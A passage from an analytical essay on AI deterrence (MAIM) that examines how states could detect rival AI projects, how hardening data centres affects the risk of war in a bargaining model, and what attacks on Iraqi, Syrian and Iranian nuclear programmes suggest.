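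Smaller sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) measures facilities in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 AI chips that would do the same work. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can usually find it if nobody is trying to hide it, because its large cooling equipment looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. Hardware totalling 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for spotting data centres that found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

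Sales records can also help investigators look for hidden projects. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a loose upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. They think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but cannot rule out a hidden one between 10,000 and 100,000. Their 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

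A determined government has other ways to hide a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that satellite images and inspections would struggle to find an underwater data centre, or a well-hidden one with strong security. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Some aircraft carriers' reactors generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might produce that much power in secret. Chip performance per watt also improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that pace, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts after five years, close to the level at which satellites begin to miss data centres.

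This trend matters less if superintelligence goes to whoever has the most computing power, since the world's largest project will probably remain hard to hide, but it matters a great deal if a modest cluster and a clever idea would be enough to build it.

### Algorithms, models and purposes

Better methods are much harder to see than hardware. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress on their own, because new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than leading American models and needed much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both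 the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point raises the same objection to MAIM and adds the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 as an earlier surprise. It argues that Washington found it much easier to detect a secret Soviet nuclear explosion. Other countries can pick up the signal from a bomb test, but a new algorithm gives off no signal until someone uses or publishes it.

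A recent case shows how far an AI project can advance before rivals hear of it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

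A foreign agency could not have detected this advance by counting chips and photographing cooling towers. Unreleased models produced it without any new building that a satellite could find. By the time most of the world heard about it, the US government already had the knowledge, so there was no project left to sabotage. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, it was a fait accompli, though a small one.

Its effect on the balance of power is probably limited. Two companies reached their results separately, so a laboratory elsewhere might soon do the same, and the statement includes a warning that American laboratories are not the only ones. By revealing that the weaknesses exist, the companies also gave other countries a reason to replace the vulnerable systems. The lasting effect may be greater suspicion, because a rival now knows that unreleased American models can make discoveries this important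 and has to guess what else they have found.

A project's purpose is also hard to see. Epoch AI maps data centres from public records and satellite images, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as acknowledging that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave it "in the dark about who uses it, and how much they use". AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and sometimes keep the arrangements secret.

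A meter on the site's power supply would reveal more. When a large model is being trained, the chips alternate between calculating and communicating with each other about once a second, and the power draw rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations of five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Of the eight disguises they then tried, only sharply varying the amount of work in each step worked well. Even against that disguise, the method caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a full day, and in small-scale tests the disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

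These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulated data centre. A rival without access to the site cannot attach the meter, so the method only works for inspections by agreement. The meter also detects a repeating pattern without showing the purpose of the work. Other repetitive work can set it off, and training a customer-service model would look much like training a model meant to automate AI research.

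An intelligence recursion might not look like training. Automated research would consist largely of running many copies of an existing model to write code and plan experiments, which from outside would resemble serving customers. So the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues most want states to deter is among the hardest to recognise from a distance. If a lagging state has a 95 per cent chance of finding the data centre but only a 60 per cent chance of working out what its owner is doing there, its chance of detecting the project is 57 per cent, well below the 76 per cent that the example requires.

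People may be the best source on a project's purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to gain confidence that no secret project exists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, but only one of its four headings covers finding covert projects. Several of these methods depend on the watched country's cooperation, which a lagging state cannot count on. It can always recruit spies, but it can seldom be sure that one of them works in the right laboratory.

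### Alarms from innocent projects

Debs and Monteiro's model assumes that a state that is not arming never produces evidence that it is, but commercial AI work produces such evidence all the time. Arnold imagines that the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. Officials in Washington might then order sabotage, and China might retaliate.

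False alarms cause a few accidents, and they also undermine deterrence even when detection is good. Suppose q is 0.8, above the threshold in the example, but one innocent project in ten also sets off the alarm. Deterrence then cannot work perfectly, because if it did, there would be no secret projects and every alarm would be false. The lagging state would learn to ignore alarms, and the leading state could then safely build in secret.

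With these numbers, the leading state builds 4 per cent of the time and the lagging state strikes after 97 per cent of alarms. The chance of a strike is about 12 per cent, and three-quarters of the strikes hit an innocent target. That is much better than when half of all projects escape notice, but the risk recurs each time the states face the same choice, and over ten rounds the chance of at least one strike is about three in four.

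Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and want states to learn to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs a consumer service. Arnold doubts that either the United States or China would do this both accurately and in time.

### Is poor visibility an objection to MAIM?

Arnold gives three further reasons why rivals may misjudge each other. Progress may come too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. It may also come from many places at once, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, several of them at more than one site. And a state that expects sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress. He fears that each side will expect the other to attack if it thinks its rival is close, and will therefore attack first.

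Hendrycks and Khoja answer Arnold as they answer their other critics, saying that such dangers come with any race to superintelligence, and add that MAIM's proposals would reduce them. A real threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept verification, which they would otherwise be slow to do. The example supports part of this, because both states are better off once detection is reliable.

But the reply does not fully answer the objection. Debs and Monteiro's result implies that the effect of a sabotage threat depends on how well the lagging state can observe AI projects. The threat deters a project without an attack if the state can see well, but if it sees badly, the same willingness to attack leads it to hit targets that contain no project. Building up the means of sabotage before the means of observation could therefore make matters worse, particularly if sabotage is easy and effective.

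Arnold thinks China can spy on American AI projects more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax and it is harder to keep spies out of an open society. Leading Chinese companies release many of their models openly, which gives outsiders some view of their work, but he expects American agencies to have much more trouble getting inside them. If the United States is the leading state, what matters most is the probability that China would detect a secret American project, and that may be fairly high. Poor security at American companies alarms Washington for good reasons, but it may also be one reason a secret American project would not be worth the risk.

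Rivals' ability to monitor each other's AI progress is unlikely to last. As Arnold observes, spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to tell apart from spying to steal its secrets and overtake it. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's espionage because it helped keep nuclear deterrence stable. But an AI company that finds a foreign agent in its systems will assume the agent came to copy its model, and will shut the agent out. The security measures that protect the model from theft also hide the company's progress from a government that only wanted to know whether the project was a threat.

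## Does hardening AI facilities bring the danger of war back?

Security that protects an AI project from spies also keeps out saboteurs. A government or company can harden a project against sabotage by burying it, spreading it over several sites, keeping backups or guarding it better. In the bargaining model, each of these lowers sabotage effectiveness, s. The lagging state decides whether to fight based on the shift in power that remains after sabotage, so a fall in s can start a war just as a rise in D can.

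### Hardening as a power shift

In the baseline example, the project would raise the leading state's chance of winning a war by 0.4. If sabotage works 60 per cent of the time, and the lagging state learns too late to respond when it fails, the project survives 40 per cent of the time. The expected shift is then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, well below the war threshold of 0.29. If the leading state hardens the project until sabotage works only 20 per cent of the time, the expected shift doubles to 0.32. This is above the threshold, so the lagging state does better to fight, even though the AI is no more powerful or closer to completion than before.

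| Sabotage effectiveness after hardening | Expected power shift | Most the lagging state can get by waiting | Its payoff from war | Its better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no hardening) | 0.16 | 9.97 | 8.00 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 8.75 | 8.00 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 8.14 | 8.00 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 7.54 | 8.00 | Fight |
| 0 | 0.40 | 6.32 | 8.00 | Fight |

The lagging state will tolerate some hardening, since peace holds until sabotage works less than 28 per cent of the time. Hardening beyond that point gives it a reason to act before the work is finished. While sabotage still works 60 per cent of the time, relying on it is worth up to 9.97 pies. Once the work is complete, the lagging state's best option is war, worth 8 pies. It would therefore give up almost 2 pies to stop the construction, or to sabotage the project while it still can. Its deadline for acting is then the end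 of construction, which may come years before any superintelligence.

If the lagging state can see that its sabotage has failed in time to respond, it goes to war. Hardening then raises the chance of war from 40 to 80 per cent if the leading state builds anyway. The lagging state still has a reason to attempt sabotage before the hardening, because an attempt with the option of war if it fails is worth 10.64 pies before the hardening and 8.88 after it.

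The leading state could try to calm its rival by promising to stay vulnerable. But hardening from 0.6 to 0.2 raises its expected gain from the project by 0.4 × 6.08, or about 2.4 pies, as long as the rival doesn't fight. Once the rival has held back, the leading state therefore has a motive to break the promise, and each month of work leaves the rival less able to punish it. The promise to share power fails for the same reason, but later.

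If a leading state were certain that hardening its project would lead to war, it would leave the project exposed, because it can expect about 9 pies that way and only 8 from a war. The temptation to harden is strongest for a government that thinks no nuclear power would go to war over a building site, as many governments probably do.

### Bunkers and background checks

A threat of attack can deter hardening, as it can deter any other build-up, if the lagging state sees the work in time. Under Debs and Monteiro's condition for secret investments, the probability of detection must be at least 1 − k/G, where k is the cost of the work and G is the leading state's gain from it, here 2.4 pies. If a bunker cost one pie, the lagging state would have to detect it 59 per cent of the time. If better computer security cost a twentieth of a pie, the lagging state would have to detect it 98 per cent of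 the time.

Rivals can't infer hostile intent just from noticing that a state's AI projects are being hardened. An AI company vets its staff, encrypts its models and repairs flaws in its software to keep out criminals and competitors, and it would do so even without foreign rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state does so anyway, and ignores warnings and demands for transparency, they think its rivals will have ample proof of its hostile intentions. That is a reasonable test for an underground data centre, but it isn't useful for judging a new background check.

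The less visible measures may also do more to bring back the danger of war. Suppose quiet methods, such as hacking or recruiting an insider, stop a project half the time, and an air strike would stop one in five of the projects that survive them. Together they give s = 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6. A bunker that defeated every air strike would leave s at 0.5 and the expected shift at 0.2, so the lagging state would still wait. Security that defeated every quiet method would leave s at 0.2, and the lagging state would fight. This example assumes that air strikes are less effective than quiet methods, as Mazarr and his RAND colleagues would expect of a campaign against hundreds of sites. If air strikes were more effective, the bunker would be the greater danger.

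In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect covert sabotage to fail. A large project could set many AI systems to work finding and fixing its own security flaws, and better surveillance could expose insiders. Cyberattacks may also be weaker than they look, since even states with leading hackers have managed few severe, well-targeted ones during wars. Rivals would then be able to threaten only missile strikes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scenario in which a state wrongly believes that a rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work, and fires on the site to uphold deterrence. They add that the situation could become unstable if even one important rival lost its covert options.

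A state in that position might also threaten targets unrelated to AI. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that if sabotage can only delay a project, the threat won't deter a determined state unless it includes such targets. Including them would turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which he considers far more likely to escalate.

### How feasible is hardening?

Burying a data centre is the slowest and most visible way to harden it. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could push spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They also say that rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest sites give off too much heat to be put underground easily.

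Delay would make a buried site expensive even before counting the cost of digging. In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) financial model of data centres, getting a site running quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. A one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. If an ordinary site takes two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten, so it would open four to eight years later. Assuming each further year of delay costs as much as the first, the loss would be at least $2 billion to $4 billion, and ten times that for a one-gigawatt site.

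No company would accept such losses to protect against an attack that may never come, but a government might. In the example, hardening is worth 2.4 years of everything two great powers dispute, and a few hundred billion dollars is small by comparison. The cost is therefore a good reason to expect commercial data centres to stay above ground, but a weaker reason to expect the same of a project that a state has decided its survival depends on.

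Semafor reported in February 2025 that companies were moving data below ground, and in some cases into sealed containers on the sea floor, though costs were still high. The fences, guards and motion detectors around an ordinary site do nothing against an air strike, whereas a buried site is isolated and has few entrances. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) also describes an expensive, specialised niche, with some sites built to survive natural disasters or even nuclear strikes. Keeping a bank's records safe in a former bunker is much easier than cooling hundreds of thousands of AI chips there. Even a well-buried AI site would need power from outside and somewhere to release its heat, and a rival that could not reach the chips might still reach the power supply or the heat outlets.

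Dispersal avoids most of this expense. Wildeford and Delaney argue that developers could train models across many linked sites. *Against racing to AGI* forecasts that better distributed computing will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for work beyond today's frontier. Neither claim rests on measurements. Chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, so long distances and slow connections slow down training. Automated research is easier to spread out, because copies of a finished model can work on separate problems with little contact. An intelligence recursion may therefore be among the easiest activities to disperse.

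Spreading a project across several sites can lower s as much as any bunker. Suppose an attack on each site has a 90 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, and any surviving site could finish the project alone.

| Number of sites | Sabotage effectiveness | Expected power shift | Lagging state's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.04 | Wait |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.16 | Wait |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.26 | Wait |
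| 15 | 0.21 | 0.32 | Fight |

Going from five sites to fifteen has almost the same effect as the hardening in the first example, and a company might do it just to be nearer cheap electricity. But the assumption about surviving sites favours the defender. If the project needed all its sites at once, spreading it out would make it easier to stop.

Backups are cheaper still. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore the last good version. In tabletop exercises he has watched, players representing the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both sides continue more slowly. He had not yet seen unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even air strikes halt AI development in these games, though he calls the sample limited.

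Rebuilding has a similar effect in a fast-growing industry. If a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and an attack destroys half of it, the factories replace the loss in about seven months, provided the attack spares them. In the model, such a short delay is worth little to the lagging state.

Evidence is thinnest on security inside AI companies. Hendrycks and Khoja considered this security lax in 2025 and said that fixing every weakness soon would take so much effort that a company would fall behind its competitors. Barnett and Scher warned that projects might not stay vulnerable, and they also doubt that slow-moving governments will develop the means of sabotage in time. A company can improve its security in months, while building a bunker takes years, so if projects do harden, the covert methods at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder will probably fail well before the violent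 ones do.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Until recently, military attacks on data centres were mostly hypothetical in this debate. On 1 March 2026, during a war in the Gulf, Iranian drones damaged three facilities belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud-computing company. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. AWS confirmed the damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes the physical damage as moderate but the disruption as extensive, reaching from banking to consumer services.

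On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran that was linked to Bank Sepah and held payroll data for the Iranian army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Some soldiers' pay was interrupted. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites that Iran planned to strike in four countries, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia facilities.

These attacks are weak evidence for MAIM. They took place between states already at war, and the known targets handled banking, commerce and payrolls, not frontier model training. Barnett and Scher had observed that most past sabotage also occurred in wartime. Still, the strikes make it harder to argue that nobody would fire on a data centre, and they showed that moderate damage can cause wide disruption. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, most American and Chinese sites lie within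 national borders, where only the most aggressive attacks would reach them. The article also warns that an economy that came to depend on a few dozen giant sites would have to plan to defend them.

The strikes have already made hardening more attractive, and Miller reports that they set off discussion in the industry about putting facilities underground. Emily Harding of CSIS wants the United States to declare that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country, without specifying which companies. Such a declaration would protect a project without any construction work. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and thinks it plausible but destabilising. Such a threat gives a rival no construction period in which to respond, although the rival may not believe it.

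### Does protection provoke or prevent an attack?

The MAIM literature mostly treats hardening as a provocation. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller instead asks how a state can avoid a preventive attack on its AI projects. He says it can protect the projects, threaten the attacker, or reassure the rival.

Protection includes active defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and enough spare capacity to recover. The defender must pay for it up front, whether or not anyone attacks, and may gain little if one weak point remains, because the attacker will target it. Mueller also notes that poor odds don't deter an attack that costs almost nothing. Good security would therefore make hackers fail more often without giving them much reason to stop trying. In the baseline example, even sabotage with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth about 0.3 pies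 to the lagging state.

Threats of punishment may be cheaper for a state that already has powerful armed forces, but they must be believable. A state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own smaller AI industry to cripple its rival's, so a threat to respond in kind is weak, especially against an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. Mueller mentions that a government could make escalation seem more likely by placing its facilities near civilians, whereas the MAIM proposal advises building them far from cities.

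Reassurance might include shared technology, greater openness, or deliberately leaving American AI vulnerable to attack. Mueller doubts that the last would be easy, because the American industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mainly to private companies. A state cannot maximize both protection and reassuring vulnerability, so it has to choose how much of each it wants.

Mueller nevertheless thinks that most protective measures pose little threat to a rival, because they add almost nothing to a state's power to attack. That is true of the walls and backups themselves, but in the bargaining model the lagging state fears what the project will produce, and protection removes its last chance to prevent it. Whether Mueller is right depends on D, the size of the power shift. If D is only 0.2, the lagging state would wait even if sabotage were impossible, and hardening would only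 discourage attacks that take little effort. If D is 0.4, the same measures lead to war.

Mazarr's case for hardening also depends on the shift in power being small or gradual. His alternative to MAIM, called Resilient Equilibrium, combines pledges not to attack each other's AI with better intelligence, continued investment and resilience, including hidden, dispersed and hardened facilities. Mazarr compares these facilities to the protected nuclear forces of the Cold War. But a missile submarine preserves the existing balance by protecting a state's ability to answer an attack, while a hardened AI project protects an attempt to change that balance. The lagging state's nuclear arsenal would be a closer equivalent to the submarine. If Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm that arsenal, it may be the source of the stability Mazarr expects.

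A more recent RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), covers both sides of this problem. Its name comes from the nuclear idea of riding out an attack, which means absorbing it and still being able to function. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It does not propose trying to win the AI race or to slow it.

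In the model, resilience lowers s, the effectiveness of sabotage, while defences against AI-enabled weapons lower D, the power shift that their owner faces. If the leading state hardens its facilities and the lagging state has no such defences, the danger of war grows. If the lagging state builds them, the result could be peaceful. When sabotage is only 20 per cent effective, the lagging state will wait rather than go to war if its defences reduce the shift from 0.4 to 0.36 or less. A leading state that hardens its projects may therefore have an interest in letting its rival become harder to defeat.

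### The ABM Treaty as a model

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay exposed to retaliation by giving up nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each could still defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each area, and a 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on this precedent when they suggest formal understandings that states will not fortify their AI projects.

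The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is an apt precedent, because a state building missile defences would have frightened its rival before they were ready, just as a state burying data centres might. But the two powers had little to give up. Mueller attributes nuclear vulnerability mainly to physics, since a few warheads do enormous damage and stopping nearly all of them is extremely hard. A promise not to build defences that wouldn't work is easy to keep. If ordinary security can defeat most sabotage of AI facilities, states would have good reason to break a promise to do without it.

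Violations of the ABM Treaty were also fairly easy to see. Interceptor sites and large radars take years to build, and American satellites found a forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, well before it was finished. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Satellites might also spot an underground data centre under construction, but they cannot detect encryption or a stricter hiring policy.

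The comparison is weakest when it comes to third parties. Good security guards against sabotage, theft and misuse together, and Hendrycks and colleagues urge developers to protect their models' weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from terrorists and other thieves. A state that left its projects open to a rival's saboteurs would leave them open to anyone else with the same skills. Missile defence raised a milder version of this problem, which led the United States to withdraw from the treaty. When President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in December 2001, he said that the treaty kept the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and "rogue states".

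States could try to protect AI facilities against theft while leaving them open to sabotage. They might guard the weights closely but keep the data centres above ground, few in number and dependent on exposed power lines. A saboteur only has to stop the machines and, unlike a thief, doesn't need to get a copy of the weights out. In the earlier example, if protection against theft cut the success rate of quiet sabotage from 50 to 20 per cent, and air strikes worked as before, total effectiveness would be 0.36. The expected shift would be 0.26, which is just small enough for the peace to hold.

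Stopping theft would also make the shift in power larger, because a lagging state that can copy the finished model does not fall far behind. If it had a 30 per cent chance of stealing the model in time to restore the balance, the expected shift would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.22 even with sabotage only 20 per cent effective, and the lagging state would wait. Without that chance of theft, the shift would be 0.32. The leading state would be asking its rival to accept both weaker sabotage and the loss of theft in order to keep terrorists out.

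The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia had little to fear from such short notice because the United States would have needed decades to build a shield against thousands of warheads, if it could build one at all. But six months is a long time in AI development, and a company could put most of its new security in place before a similar notice period ended.

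## What did attacks on nuclear programmes do to secrecy and hardening?

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War, and the results are the closest historical evidence of how sabotage might affect an AI project. Sabotage can keep the expected power shift small, but a rival that has suffered one attack may hide or harden its next project, which makes later sabotage less likely to work. The important facts in each case are how long the attack delayed the programme and how easily outsiders could see and hit it afterwards.

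### Israel's raid on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel began with covert methods, much as MAIM's escalation ladder prescribes. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse, damaging the reactor cores meant for Iraq. The project continued, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of the two reactors before it had started operating. The raid took less than two minutes, and no Israelis died.

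Estimates of how long the Osiraq raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme range from 15 years to almost nothing. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, gave the 15-year figure. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005) that the raid did not substantially slow Iraq. Much depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms, and the estimates of the reactor's output that Reiter collected differ by a factor of 25. The highest is from Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the most able defender of the raid.

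| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |

All these figures depend on Iraq being able to make plutonium unnoticed, which Reiter doubts. French technicians worked at the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, would have inspected it regularly. Collecting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, and France could have cut off the fuel.

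Tamsett argues that the raid worked because it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium for uranium enrichment, which it had not mastered when the Gulf War stopped the programme in 1991. Reiter answers that by 1990 Iraq had a working centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, and that its chief nuclear scientist expected enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Iraqi engineers also had not finished designing a weapon, so he thinks Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 with or without the raid.

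*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on Iraqi sources that had only recently become available and combines parts of both accounts. In her account, the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before and pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Even so, a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

### What Iraq did next

According to Reiter, the Iraqi programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to work on it and eventually run it, telling him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was destroyed while the real work continued elsewhere. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence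 service, taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their facilities, mask sources of heat, and construct buildings whose walls would blow away in an explosion, leaving the frame standing for quick repair.

These measures, which an AI project might also take against sabotage, worked. Inspectors were shocked by how much they found after the 1991 war (The Independent, *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor*, 2021). State Department intelligence analysts had already judged in August 1981 that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have strengthened its interest in acquiring the bomb.

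Scholars disagree about whether the raid caused the secrecy. If Saddam already had a weapons programme, the raid only changed how he pursued it. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, eighteen months before the raid. But the order is known from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose honesty other insiders dispute. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, said weapons work began only after the raid, which Reiter thinks is probably an overstatement. Braut-Hegghammer's view is closer to Khadduri's. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises her as finding that the Iraqi effort was drifting before 1981 and had little political momentum.

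Reiter accepts that effective inspections might eventually have driven Iraq into secrecy without the raid, but thinks this would have happened later. The American investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 also concluded, in the Duelfer Report, that losing the reactor compelled Iraq to pursue "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). Saddam may have wanted a bomb all along, but Iraq expanded the programme and tried to hide it only after the raid.

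Israel was also lucky that Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, which gave a US-led coalition reason to bomb the programme and inspectors the power to dismantle it. Without that blunder, according to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Iraq might have acquired the deterrent that Israel thought it had prevented. The article uses the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less safe in the long run.

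### From the 1998 bombing to the 2003 invasion

Iraq obstructed the inspectors through much of the 1990s, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days. They aimed mostly at headquarters, security forces, air defences and missile plants. American officials said the strikes had set the missile programme back by at least a year. The nuclear programme had ended in 1991, leaving almost no nuclear work to delay.

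The inspectors left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back in until November 2002. The bombing was not the only cause, because Iraq had already stopped cooperating. But it ended what remained of the inspections, which had been the best source of information about Iraqi weapons, and other governments had to guess for nearly four years.

In March 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq, largely on the ground that Saddam was rebuilding his banned weapons. The Duelfer Report later found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro's theory predicts this kind of mistake, a preventive war against a state that is not arming, when a rival cannot tell whether a secret project exists.

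The consequences of the 1981 Osirak raid contributed to the mistake. Iraq had deceived inspectors throughout the 1980s, so its later denials were hard to believe, even though they were true. American leaders also overestimated what force could achieve. Reiter lists Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and Colin Powell among the officials who publicly endorsed the view that the raid had worked.

Better information would not necessarily have prevented the war. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the inspectors who had returned to Iraq in 2002 reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the US government did not trust this finding. The detection probability in the model therefore depends only partly on satellites and inspectors, because a government that has been fooled before may discount good evidence of innocence.

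### Syria's reactor

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials later described it as a nearly complete reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared away the wreckage and put up another building on the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

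The raid on Syria's reactor is the clearest success for an attacker. No replacement reactor has come to light, but civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so the lack of a known replacement can't be credited entirely to the raid. Syria had concealed the reactor from the start, so the attack did not drive the programme into hiding.

Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the 2007 raid until 2018, which made it easier for President Assad to do nothing without losing face. That supports Hendrycks and Khoja's point that anonymous or unacknowledged sabotage is less likely to escalate. Israeli planners could not have been sure that Syria would hold back, though. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, discusses the 1981 and 2007 attacks and lists missile fire and all-out war among the possible responses to such a strike, especially from a country with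 a common border.

The difference between Iraq and Syria fits a hypothesis in Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has advanced. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and be unable to find another supplier. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and has powerful people at home who want to protect their investment, so an attack may speed up its programme. A state between these stages may respond in either way. She admits it is hard to generalise from so few cases, but she named Iran in 2011 as a state in the most advanced group.

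### Stuxnet and the buried plant at Fordow

Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010 by making them spin at harmful speeds while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. American officials told the *New York Times* in 2012 that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who examined the plant's output, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet had little lasting effect and may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses.

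Unlike the bombings of Iraq, Stuxnet did not stop outsiders from monitoring the programme it targeted. Inspectors kept visiting Natanz, and analysts estimated the damage partly from the centrifuge counts in the inspectors' reports. This is some evidence that the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder reduce transparency less than the higher ones, although they also seem to cause shorter delays.

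Iran began protecting its nuclear programme before Stuxnet damaged it. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, which it was building under a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Western leaders, whose intelligence agencies had been watching the site, announced it publicly a few days later. Iran said that threats of military attack had led it to set up protected back-up centres.

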